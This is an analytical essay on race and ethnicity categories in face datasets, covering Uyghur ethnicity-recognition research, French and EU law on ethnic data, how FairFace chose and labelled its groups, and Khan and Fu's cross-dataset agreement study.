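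The Chinese work is the most disputed. For *Facial Feature Discovery for Ethnicity Recognition* (2018), Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of faces from China of Tibetans, Koreans and Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in the north-west. The researchers' software located landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, measured the distances between pairs of them, and selected the distances that best separated the three groups. The researchers used these distances to derive three T-shaped facial regions that they found effective for recognising ethnicity. The regions did not work well for recognising individuals, so the method was of little use for ordinary face recognition.

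Police in China were already using software to look for Uyghurs. In the New York Times article *One Month, 500,000 Face Scans*, Mozur (2019) reported that authorities in the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia had run a system 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghur. At the time, China was detaining large numbers of Uyghurs in camps that the government described as centres for training and countering extremism. The research and the police systems both inferred a person's ethnic group from the face, so they are connected whether or not the police used this particular dataset.

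Such a system could cause harm even if it were inaccurate. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 1,000 of them Uyghur, software that correctly classified 95% of Uyghurs and 95% of everyone else would flag 950 Uyghurs and 49,950 other people. About 98% of those flagged would not be Uyghur, but nearly every Uyghur in the city would still come to the attention of the police.

In *The Ethical Questions That Haunt Facial-Recognition Research*, published in Nature, Van Noorden (2020) reported that in September 2019 four researchers asked the publisher, Wiley, to retract the paper. Wiley at first declined, saying that the paper concerned a technology and not its application. Van Noorden also found papers on recognising Uyghurs or other Chinese minorities in publications from Springer Nature, Elsevier and the IEEE.

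Wiley's distinction is reasonable for a method with many uses, such as finding the edges of a face in a photograph, but it is much weaker for software that infers whether someone is Uyghur. A developer who needs that information to balance a dataset or measure an error gap can ask the people photographed, so the software is most useful when nobody has asked them.

### What French and EU law allow

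France has no official list of ethnic groups for dataset creators to copy. Its constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In 2007, the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective facts but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Official surveys therefore ask about nationality and place of birth, and some also ask where a person's parents were born.

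This approach can reveal discrimination against immigrants and their children, but not against later generations. On the census form, a woman whose grandparents came from Algeria and whose parents were born in Lyon is indistinguishable from any other French citizen. NIST's tests by country of birth do not include France, so software could make more errors on her face without either source showing it.

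French data protection law prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin but allows exceptions, including explicit consent, so the common claim that ethnic statistics are illegal in France is overstated. A laboratory that photographs volunteers and asks for their consent is in a very different legal position from one that downloads strangers' pictures and has annotators guess their ethnicity.

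The same is broadly true across the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data. Article 9 forbids processing it unless an exception applies. One exception is consent. Another covers scientific research and statistics, but it requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned. Removing names from the files may not exempt them from these rules, because a clear photograph of a face can identify someone.

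Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act has banned selling or using systems that sort people by race from biometric data. The ban also covers inferring traits such as political opinions and sexual orientation. It exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, and categorising biometric data in law enforcement. An ethnicity classifier could therefore be legal or illegal depending on how it is used. Running it over a lawfully obtained dataset to see which groups are missing appears to fall within the dataset exception, but running it on customers as they walk into a shop does not.

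The word "lawfully" limits the exception considerably. A developer can't rely on it for photographs collected in breach of the GDPR, and many face datasets consist of pictures taken from the web without asking anyone.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, the amendment adds two prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that it also extends the legal basis for processing sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and reduce bias. Under the conditions provisionally agreed in May, as described by the legal blog Inside Privacy, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Face recognition that fails more often for one ethnic group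 could plausibly meet these conditions, for example if a police force or an employer relied on it.

This helps companies audit their own systems more than it helps anyone publish a dataset. The Act's original version allowed developers to use sensitive data to find and correct bias only in high-risk systems and under strict conditions. The developer had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It could not pass the sensitive data to others, and it had to delete them once it had corrected the bias. A public face dataset with ethnicity labels is meant to be shared and kept, so its creators would need another legal basis, most obviously the explicit consent of the people in the photographs.

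## How FairFace chose and labelled its seven groups

Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo, of the University of California, Los Angeles, released *FairFace* as a preprint in 2019 and published a revised version in 2021. They adapted the US government's official list of ethnicity categories, which was not designed for photographs, to sort pictures of people from many countries. They argued that existing collections consisted largely of White faces, so software trained on them worked unevenly on everyone else. They wanted similar numbers of faces from each major group, so they had to define those groups.

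### From the census list to seven groups

Kärkkäinen and Joo explain the taxonomy in one short paragraph. They began with six groups, which they call a "commonly accepted race classification" from the US Census Bureau, and changed most of them.

| Group on the starting list | What Kärkkäinen and Joo did with it |
|---|---|
| White | Split off Middle Eastern |
| Black | Kept it |
| Asian | Split it into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian |
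| Latino | Kept it, as a race |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | Dropped it |
| Native American | Dropped it |

The description "commonly accepted" is fair for the United States, but the photographs came from all over the world. Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the racial taxonomies used in machine learning are centred on the United States and apply poorly elsewhere, particularly in Europe, where race categories are uncommon. FairFace is open to this criticism, since the Brazilian census category *parda*, for example, has no equivalent among its seven groups. Still, most of the changes FairFace made to the list made it less American. For example, the US standard of the time counted Middle Eastern people as White, while FairFace gave them their own group.

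Kärkkäinen and Joo give two reasons for the splits, and the two are in tension. They write that the new groups "look clearly distinct". Elsewhere they concede that Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern faces resemble East Asian and White ones, but argue that leaving out such major groups is "a strong form of discrimination". The discrimination argument is better, because software failing on people from the Middle East would matter whether or not a stranger can recognise a Middle Eastern face. It justifies including these people in a dataset, but it doesn't show that annotators can identify them by eye.

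Distinct appearance is also a poor rule for deciding when to stop dividing groups. Somalis and Nigerians differ in average appearance, as do Finns and Sicilians, yet FairFace has one Black group and one White group. People in India can sort northern from southern Indian faces somewhat better than chance, but FairFace has one Indian group. The published description lists no countries for any group, so two careful annotators could disagree about whether a Pakistani face is Indian or whether a Turkish face is White or Middle Eastern. The 2019 preprint of *FairFace* warned that race is "not a discrete concept" and needs a clear definition before data collection. The 2021 version omits that sentence.

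### Latino as a race

The treatment of Latino people is the most disputed step. Congress first defined the group in law in 1976, without mentioning appearance. According to Pew Research Center's *U.S. Hispanics Are Divided on Whether Their Identity Helps or Hurts Them*, the law described Americans of Spanish origin as people who identify with a Spanish-speaking background and trace their descent to a Spanish-speaking country.

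Many Latinos do not think of "Latino" as their main identity. When Pew Research Center surveyed 4,923 Hispanic adults in October 2025, 53% said they most often described themselves by their country of origin, as in "Cuban" or "Mexican American", while only 27% most often used a broad term such as "Hispanic" or "Latino".

Kärkkäinen and Joo nevertheless treat Latino as something that observers can judge from a face. This is difficult because, as they note, Asian immigrants in Latin America can be of Latino ethnicity. FairFace allows only one label per face, so annotators would probably label a Peruvian woman with four Japanese grandparents East Asian, many Afro-Cubans Black, and many Argentines with Italian grandparents White. The Latino group is then left with people who look the way annotators expect a Latino person to look.

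The group is labelled "Latino_Hispanic" in the released files, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for FairFace*. Under the 1976 definition, a Spaniard in the United States is Hispanic and a Brazilian is not, while everyday use of "Latino" tends to include the Brazilian and exclude the Spaniard. The combined label could therefore cover both of them or only people who fit both words.

There is still a reasonable case for including a Latino group. A landlord who refuses to rent to people who "look Latino" is acting on appearance, however the census classifies them, and a tester without a Latino group can't check whether software fails on the same people. OMB's 2024 standard also lists Hispanic or Latino alongside the other groups, but it has people choose their own category. FairFace's category depends on whether strangers can recognize it from a face, and the dataset's own tests give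 some evidence on that.

### Collecting the photographs

Many earlier datasets used pictures of celebrities and politicians. Others came from web searches for phrases such as "Asian boy", which tend to return stereotypical faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo wanted pictures of ordinary people, so they started from YFCC100M, a huge collection that Yahoo had assembled from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They ran face-detection software on it without choosing images beforehand, and kept faces at least 50 pixels wide and high. They used only photographs with Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use and modification.

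A simple random sample would have been mostly White, so they proceeded in stages:

1. They drew 7,125 faces at random from the whole collection, ignoring location, and paid annotators to label them.
2. They used those labels to estimate the mix of groups in photographs from each country.
3. They adjusted how many images to take from each country, so that White faces would not dominate.
4. Once they had enough White faces from the United States and Europe, they stopped sampling there.

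They added some images from Twitter, newspapers and other websites, and finished with 108,501.

The first sample was a rough guide, since if its 7,125 faces came from 150 countries, the average country supplied fewer than 50. A larger problem is that the method links a person's group to where the picture was taken. Because collection stopped in the United States and Europe, the dataset probably has few Black Americans or British Indians compared with people photographed in Africa or India. Cameras and lighting also vary between places, and a model may learn to use those differences to predict a person's group.

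The result is only roughly balanced. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) report 16,527 White faces and 9,216 Middle Eastern faces in the training images, with between 10,795 and 13,367 in each of the other groups. Equal shares would be about 12,392. The groups are still far more even than in most datasets of the time. The FairFace paper's full title also mentions balance in age, but only about 4% of the people in the training images are 60 or older. The public files contain 97,698 images, about 10,800 fewer than the published total, perhaps because Kärkkäinen and Joo kept some back for testing.

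FairFace dropped its categories for Pacific Islanders and Native Americans during collection because the researchers had found very few examples. That is a sensible reason not to report results for a group, since an error rate measured on, for example, thirty faces isn't useful. But the number of examples depended partly on where the researchers looked. They could have used the same method that took them beyond Europe to look for photographs from Samoa, Tonga or Fiji, although Flickr may have few suitable ones.

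FairFace probably also includes some people from the categories it dropped, labelled as members of another group. Tens of millions of Indigenous people live in Latin America, and annotators who saw a Quechua or Maya face had to choose from the remaining groups. Many of them would have picked Latino.

### How annotators voted

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two of them agreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted that answer as correct. If all three differed, the researchers sent the image to three new workers and discarded it if those workers did not agree either.

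This majority vote treats clear and doubtful faces very differently. Suppose that 40% of workers would call Nadia Indian, 30% Latina, 20% Middle Eastern and 10% White. The chance that three workers give three different answers is

6 × (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.30

Her photograph therefore has a 70% chance of getting a label in the first round. If the same two-out-of-three rule applies in the second, the chance that it fails both rounds and is thrown out is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. A face that 90% of workers would label the same way, with the rest split evenly between two other groups, has about a 0.02% chance of being thrown out, roughly 1/500 of the chance for Nadia's.

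FairFace would keep most photographs of Nadia and label about half of those Indian, even though 60% of workers would have chosen something else. Hugging Face lists a single race value for each image and no vote counts, so a developer who downloads the data can't distinguish Nadia's label from one on which all the workers agreed.

Kärkkäinen and Joo still considered the labels too noisy. They trained a model on the labels, ran it on the same faces, and rechecked each face where the model's prediction differed from the workers' answer. The researchers themselves therefore made the final decision on the disputed faces. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, also describes the curators as doing this check by hand.

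The check can catch careless mistakes with little extra work. If two workers click the wrong button for an obviously East Asian face, the model's prediction will probably differ from their label, and a person can correct it. But a model learns what most members of a group look like, so its prediction will also differ from the workers' label for people who look unusual for their group.

Two workers might label a light-skinned man from Lahore Indian while the model predicts White. A researcher then has to choose between the two labels from the photograph, knowing nothing about the man's family. If the researcher sides with the model, the Indian group loses one of its lighter-skinned faces. Over thousands of images, decisions like this would make each group look more uniform than the people it represents. Nobody rechecks faces on which the workers and the model make the same mistake.

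How often this happened is unknown, because the published description doesn't include the number of labels the researchers checked or changed. The team that cleaned MORPH added a column marking every change, and a similar column in FairFace would have provided this information.

### What the variety of faces achieved

To test the dataset, Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same type of neural network, ResNet-34, on FairFace and on three older collections. UTKFace has about 20,000 faces, some from MORPH. LFWA+ has 13,000 faces from news photographs, and CelebA has 200,000 pictures of celebrities. Since the type of network was the same, differences in accuracy should come from the training images.

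The main test used photographs from sources that none of the four datasets had drawn on. The researchers sampled 5,000 faces from tweets sent in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, 8,000 from pictures posted by news organisations, and 8,000 from a collection of protest images. Mechanical Turk workers labelled these too. Each model then classified every face as male or female, and the researchers calculated its accuracy separately for the men and women of each race, 14 groups in all.

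| Training data | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 14 groups | Group with the lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 94.4% | 3.2 points | East Asian men, 87.3% |
| CelebA | 86.6% | 8.3 points | East Asian men, 65.3% |
| UTKFace | 85.9% | 7.8 points | Middle Eastern women, 73.0% |
| LFWA+ | 76.6% | 19.6 points | Black women, 43.2% |

The standard deviation measures how far the groups' accuracies typically lie from the average, so a lower figure means accuracy is more even across groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo also take the logarithm of the ratio of the highest group accuracy to the lowest, which is zero if all groups have the same accuracy. For FairFace it is log₁₀(0.991 ÷ 0.873), or 0.055, and for UTKFace it is log₁₀(0.978 ÷ 0.730), or 0.127.

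The size of the dataset doesn't explain the improvement. A model trained on only 9,000 FairFace images classified gender with an overall accuracy of 92.6%, according to the 2019 preprint of *FairFace*. A model trained on UTKFace reached 90.4% with more than twice as many images, and one trained on CelebA reached 87.0% with more than twenty times as many.

It is less clear that racial balance was the cause. Much of the difference between the FairFace and UTKFace models is in the gap between their accuracy for men and for women. Averaged over the seven races, the UTKFace model correctly classified 92% of men and 80% of women, while the FairFace model correctly classified 95% and 94%. When Kärkkäinen and Joo combined men and women and compared only races, the standard deviations in accuracy were almost the same, at 3.03 points for FairFace and 3.34 for UTKFace.

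That last comparison slightly understates FairFace's advantage, because pooling the sexes hides a gain among women. The UTKFace model's accuracy for women ranged from 73.0% to 86.4% depending on race, and the FairFace model's from 90.6% to 96.0%. But the datasets also differ in age, pose and picture quality, any of which could affect accuracy. To isolate the effect of racial balance, a researcher could train one model on a balanced set of FairFace images and another on a mostly White set of the same size.

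These results don't show that the seven groups are the right ones. The researchers used the categories during collection to avoid gathering even more White faces, but sampling equally from twenty regions of the world might have produced as much variety without race labels.

The labels were more directly useful when Kärkkäinen and Joo tested four commercial services in August 2019. They used 7,476 FairFace images of adults, with equal numbers from each race, gender and age group. Face++, a Chinese service, correctly identified the gender of 87.6% of East Asian women but only 77.0% of Indian women. A single Asian category would have hidden this difference. IBM's service was right for 91.0% of White women and 75.8% of Black women. Any of the services may have changed since, but the method is still sound, because even categories without clear boundaries can reveal a difference of ten points.

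### Whether the groups look distinct

To compare race prediction results with UTKFace, *FairFace* merged its seven groups into four (White, Black, Asian and Indian). On FairFace's own images, the model's prediction matched the race label for 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of non-White faces. The code released with the paper includes one model for four groups and another for seven.

Both figures probably overstate how well the model performs. Merging groups hides some of the most likely mistakes, since a Filipino face that the model classifies as Chinese still counts as correctly Asian. None of the four groups is Latino, so the figures don't measure how well the model recognises that category. If the test images went through the same voting and checking as the rest, that process had already removed the most doubtful faces.

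The 2019 preprint of *FairFace* reports the model's results on the tweets, news pictures and protest images without merging the seven groups. The 2021 version moves its detailed accuracy table to the supplementary material. The researchers trained three versions of the model, each on a different number of images.

| Group | 9,000 training images | 18,000 training images | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
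| White | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.8% |
| Black | 75.6% | 77.9% | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 64.1% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 54.4% | 62.5% | 74.2% |
| Indian | 53.1% | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 31.5% | 35.5% | 37.6% |
| Latino | 28.1% | 27.9% | 24.7% |

The model agreed with the workers on only a quarter of Latino faces and just over a third of Southeast Asian ones, compared with the roughly 14% expected from random guessing among seven groups. Accuracy was 88.3% with the two Asian groups merged, so most errors on Southeast Asian faces came from confusing them with East Asian ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the groups "look clearly distinct".

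More training images improved accuracy for every group except Latino, where it fell slightly. The gain for Middle Eastern faces was almost 20 points. If the Latino category had a consistent look that was merely hard to learn, the extra examples should have helped. It is more likely that the workers who labelled the outside photographs drew the category's boundary differently from those who labelled the training images. Inconsistent labelling and model mistakes both lower the score, and the test can't separate them.

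Later models did not do much better on FairFace's labels. When AlDahoul and colleagues tested several systems on the dataset's validation images in 2024, FairFace's own seven-group model scored 72% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 68%. The best result, 75.7%, came from a Google model that the researchers had trained further on FairFace. Merging the two Asian groups raised the scores to 77.7%, 76.4% and 81.1%, respectively. Newer systems may score higher, but if two annotators can reasonably disagree about a face, even a better model can't reliably predict which label the dataset uses.

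By contrast, the classifier in the recent paper *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* did best on Latino and Middle Eastern faces, with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.92. F1 scores fall when a model misses members of a group or wrongly includes others. Southeast Asian faces had the lowest score of the named groups, 0.84, mainly because the classifier confused them with East Asian faces. However, its training data excluded faces that the labelling models had labelled differently, while FairFace includes many people whose group is harder to recognise.

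In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used image generators to make faces of six races and asked each of 19 volunteers to label 300 of the pictures by race. They counted a label as correct if it matched the race named in the prompt. The volunteers correctly labelled about 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the White faces. They labelled the Latino faces Latino and Middle Eastern about equally often, and they labelled the Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern.

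The team also measured how well FairFace's model separates the groups in its internal representations of the same faces. They divided the distance between two groups' centres by the typical spread within those groups. This ratio was between 5.96 and 7.02 for pairs drawn from White, Black and Asian, but only between 0.11 and 0.48 for pairs drawn from Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern, so those last three groups overlap almost completely. Wei and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is not specific to FairFace. The volunteers' answers support this conclusion, but the distances don't, because they come from FairFace's own model.

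The generators may draw these groups badly. Wei and colleagues noticed that some generators' "Indian" faces closely resembled Latino ones, so the volunteers' answers may have been scored against wrong labels. But the team also ran FairFace's model on the Chicago Face Database, a set of photographs of real people, and there too it did substantially worse on Latino and Indian faces than on the other groups.

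## Whether datasets with the same category names agree

Many face datasets have categories called White, Black, Asian and Indian. Reducing a system's errors on the Black faces in one dataset should also reduce its errors on Black faces in the others, provided the datasets put similar people in that category. To find out whether they do, Khan and Fu trained an ethnicity classifier on each of four datasets and had all four label the same faces. The classifiers agreed far more often than they would by chance, but they agreed much more about some groups than others.

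### How the creators built the datasets

One of the four datasets was FairFace, whose labels come mostly from online workers' votes. The other three include fewer people and rely more on software, public records or their creators' judgement for their labels.

Robinson, Livitz and colleagues introduced BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild) in *Face Recognition* (2020). It has 100 women and 100 men in each of four groups (Asian, Black, Indian and White), with 25 photographs of each person, or 20,000 images in total. They started with the celebrities in VGGFace2. One model predicted each person's ethnicity from the name, and others predicted ethnicity and gender from the face. From the hundreds of candidates for each subgroup of one ethnicity and gender, the researchers picked 100 by hand. Four face recognition experts checked that everyone belonged in the assigned subgroup, according to *Balancing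 Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021). Fu helped to build BFW before comparing it with the other datasets.

*Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) describes RFW, a dataset built from MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's celebrity collection. RFW has four categories, Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian, each with about 10,000 photographs of 3,000 people. The team chose Asian and Indian people by looking up celebrities' nationality in Freebase. For Caucasian and African people, it used race-estimation software from Face++ and kept a person only if the software gave most of their photographs the same race. The team also checked some of the less confident results by hand. RFW's labels therefore record nationality for two groups and appearance for the other two. A British actor with Nigerian parents could be in the African group, but one with Indian parents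 might be missing from the Indian group because of her nationality.

Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, created LAOFIW (Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild), partly to train software to ignore ancestry. They searched Bing for 43 terms such as "German" and "Polish", together with "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl". After removing duplicates, they had 14,000 images, which they sorted by hand into four ancestral origins: sub-Saharan Africa, Europe, East Asia and the Indian subcontinent. They chose these four because they considered them visually distinct. The labels don't come from people's own accounts of their ancestry.

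Khan and Fu treated the four lists as equivalent, merging FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian groups to match the others. They used 71,781 FairFace images, roughly the number of public images left after removing the Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Observers find those two groups especially hard to identify, so the experiment left out some of the cases most likely to cause disagreement.

### Accuracy at home and elsewhere

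Khan and Fu used a ResNet-50 neural network, pretrained on a large collection of general images, for each classifier. They rotated and scaled every photograph so that the eyes were level and in the same place. They trained each classifier on 80% of the faces in its own dataset and kept the other 20% for testing it on that dataset.

| Classifier's training data | BFW faces | FairFace faces | LAOFIW faces | RFW faces | Average on the other three datasets |
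|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Classifiers trained on one dataset labeled faces from the others far more accurately than the 25% expected from random guessing among four categories, so the datasets' labels have a lot in common. But accuracy was often lower than on the classifier's own dataset. It dropped from 90.3% to 72.2% for the classifier trained on BFW, compared with a drop from 85.7% to 81.0% for the one trained on FairFace. One likely reason is that BFW shows only 800 people, so its classifier was trained on much less varied faces.

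These drops are hard to interpret because some datasets' faces are easier to label than others. The classifier trained on FairFace did better on RFW than on FairFace itself, and the one trained on LAOFIW did better on both BFW and RFW than on LAOFIW. A fairer comparison tests all four classifiers on the same faces. On each dataset, the classifier trained on it was the most accurate, beating the average of the other three by about 18 percentage points on FairFace, 10 on RFW, 7 on BFW and 5 on LAOFIW.

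Part of that lead may come from recognising individuals. For this test, Khan and Fu describe splitting each dataset by photograph rather than by person, so different photographs of the same celebrity could have been in both the training and test sets for BFW and RFW. FairFace and LAOFIW mostly have one photograph per person, so this can't explain FairFace's large lead.

Higher accuracy on the dataset a classifier was trained on also doesn't prove that the datasets' creators had different ideas about race. Khan and Fu adapted their method from Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who in 2011 trained software to recognise objects such as cars in one collection of photographs and tested it on others. Accuracy also fell on those other collections, although people hardly disagree about what a car is. The collections differed in the style, angle and subject of their photographs, as face datasets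 do.

### Agreement by category

Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, unlike accuracy, does not treat one dataset's labels as correct. It compares how often several labellers agree with how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that four classifiers label four faces. All of them label the first face Black and the second Asian. Three label the third face White and one labels it South Asian. Three label the last face South Asian and one labels it White. Four classifiers make six pairs, so 6, 6, 3 and 3 pairs agree on the four faces, which is 18 out of 24, or 75%. Each category received a quarter of the labels, so two labels drawn at random would match 25% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

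(0.75 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.67

Khan and Fu calculated kappa for the faces in each category of each dataset.

| Category | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

On average, the classifiers agreed most about Black faces and least about White ones, but on LAOFIW's images, agreement about White faces was almost as high as about Black faces. Agreement was lowest on FairFace's images in all four categories. Averaged across categories, kappa ranges from 0.57 for FairFace to 0.75 for RFW. Agreement therefore depended about as much on a face's dataset as on its category.

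Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the faces belong to one group. Suppose four classifiers label 27 faces, and all but one of the 108 labels are White. The standard formula estimates chance agreement from the labels themselves, so it gives about 98%, and kappa comes out near zero despite almost perfect agreement. Khan and Fu report kappas as high as 0.96 for single ethnic groups, so they presumably estimated chance agreement another way, such as a fixed 25%. If they used 25%, an average kappa of 0.78 for Black faces means that two classifiers agreed about 84% of the time, and 0.615 for White faces means about 71%.

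Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets include a wider variety of White and South Asian faces than of Black and Asian ones. Differences between the category lists could also explain the low figure for White. BFW and RFW, unlike FairFace, have no Latino or Middle Eastern category, so their creators may have labelled a Lebanese or Mexican celebrity White, chosen another category or left the person out. The four datasets can therefore have different boundaries for "White" even if their creators would all describe a typical White person the same way.

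The disagreement was also concentrated among particular people. BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person, so Khan and Fu could score each person by the share of their labels that matched their most common one. For a person with 25 photographs, the four classifiers produce 100 labels, and if 90 of them are White, the score is 0.9. Every category had many people with high scores and many with low ones. Random mistakes would have been spread more evenly.

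A low score, such as 0.5, can still have two causes. Two classifiers might label all 25 photographs White while the other two label them all South Asian, which would suggest that the datasets' rules conflict. Or all four classifiers' labels might vary from one photograph to the next, which would suggest that the person is hard to classify under any of the rules.

### Conflicting rules or gaps in the data

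Two classifiers may disagree about a face because similar faces were labeled differently in their training data, or because one classifier's training data had no similar faces. To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts with no people in common and trained a new classifier on each part. Each of the three classifiers had only a third as much data, but the labels came from the same process. They should have disagreed more than the original four classifiers if gaps in the data were the main problem, and less if conflicting labeling rules were.

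The table shows the kappa for each set of classifiers. Khan and Fu did not test the sets of three on their own dataset.

| Faces to label | Original four | Three from BFW | Three from FairFace | Three from LAOFIW | Three from RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 0.67 | – | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FairFace | 0.55 | 0.62 | – | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| LAOFIW | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | – | 0.75 |
| RFW | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 | – |

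For BFW, FairFace and RFW, the three classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset agreed with one another more than the original four classifiers did in all nine comparisons. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets have conflicting rules. LAOFIW's three classifiers, however, agreed less than the original four in every comparison. LAOFIW was the smallest dataset, with 9,906 images in this experiment, so each classifier had only about 3,300. That may have been too few to learn consistent rules, although the BFW classifiers agreed more than the original four after seeing only about 267 people each.

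This is weaker evidence for conflicting rules than Khan and Fu suggest, because the three parts of a dataset share the same kinds of photographs and the same gaps, as well as the same labelling rules. If BFW has no Ethiopian celebrities, for example, the three classifiers trained on its parts might all make the same mistake about an Ethiopian face, and the test would count this as agreement. A better test would label one set of photographs several times, following each dataset's procedure, and train a classifier on each set of labels. Any differences between the classifiers would then have to come from the labels.

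### Eight ethnic groups

Khan and Fu collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups to find out which faces the classifiers disagreed about. They chose two groups from each of four broad regions and looked for pairs that lived far apart, hoping for large differences in appearance.

| Ethnic group | Region | Photographs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | East Asia | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 27 | 0.94 |
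| Gambian | West Africa | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | East Africa | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | Southeast Asia | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | Western South Asia | 27 | 0.35 |

In each pair, the classifiers agreed much more about one group than the other. Khan and Fu argue that the categories partly encode stereotypes. On this view, the classifiers often agree about Black faces because the datasets show a narrow range of Black people, mostly of West or Central African descent, like most African Americans. Ethiopians look different on average, so the classifiers are less consistent about them. Khan and Fu also noticed that, among people labelled White, the classifiers were most likely to agree about those who were blond.

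The samples are small, but the largest differences are too big to be explained by sampling alone. In a group of 27, changing one face from complete agreement to a two-against-two split lowers kappa by about 0.03, if chance agreement is fixed at 25%, while the gap between Icelandic and Balochi faces is 0.59. But a different set of photographs could easily reverse the order of the Ethiopian, Sardinian and Filipino groups. The samples may also be less informative than their size suggests, because several pictures from one festival would share the same light and similar clothing.

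Image quality is harder to rule out. Khan and Fu took the photographs from lists of public figures, ethnic festivals and the work of travel photographers, but they don't say which sources supplied which groups. If the Icelandic pictures were mostly official portraits of politicians and the Balochi ones were mostly travel pictures taken in strong sunlight, the classifiers might have agreed more about the Icelanders for that reason alone. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) found that head pose, brightness and image quality were important in explaining differences between groups in face matching. Poor images could also help explain the low agreement on FairFace, which accepted quite small faces. A researcher could reduce the problem by using official portraits of politicians for all eight groups.

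The list of categories more likely caused the Balochi result. Balochi people live mainly in Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan, so a taxonomy with a Middle Eastern category might reasonably put many of them there. The classifiers could only assign Black, White, Asian or South Asian. Nadia, who has Lebanese grandparents, would have been hard to classify for the same reason. Disagreement in such cases may only show that the list has no suitable category.

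The Filipino result is more surprising. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that read both images and text, and two of them labelled 73% to 84% of FairFace's Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. The same mistake would not have lowered agreement in Khan and Fu's experiment, because they had merged East and Southeast Asians, so some of their classifiers must often have put Filipinos outside the Asian category. This may be because FairFace deliberately includes Southeast Asians while LAOFIW's category is East Asia.

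"Stereotype" covers two problems here. A dataset may have very few Ethiopians, or it may have many but label them as something other than Black. Khan and Fu did not count the Ethiopians in any of the datasets, so their results can't show which problem is more common. A researcher could find out for BFW and RFW, because the people in them are celebrities whose backgrounds are often public.

The way the creators chose the faces is better evidence of stereotyping. Only people whose photographs the Face++ software mostly assigned to one race could enter RFW's Caucasian and African groups. BFW's candidates had to pass classifiers based on names and faces before anyone looked at them. These steps favour people who look typical of their group. RFW's African faces had the highest agreement of any category in the study, at 0.90. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because RFW's Caucasian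 faces passed the same filter and scored only 0.73.

This selection also weakens an argument for the categories. Robinson and colleagues found that when face recognition software mistook one person in BFW for another, the two usually belonged to the same subgroup, and they concluded that the categories are meaningful for face recognition. But the selection had probably removed many people who did not fit clearly into one subgroup, so the subgroups would look more separate in BFW than in the general population.

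Khan and Fu's interpretation has a related weakness because almost any kappa could count against the categories. They treat low agreement as evidence that a category is unreliable and high agreement as a possible sign of stereotyping. The comparison of ethnic groups is useful because, if the classifiers had agreed about Ethiopians as much as about Gambians, it would have been much harder to defend the claim that the datasets encode a narrow concept of Black people.

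### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

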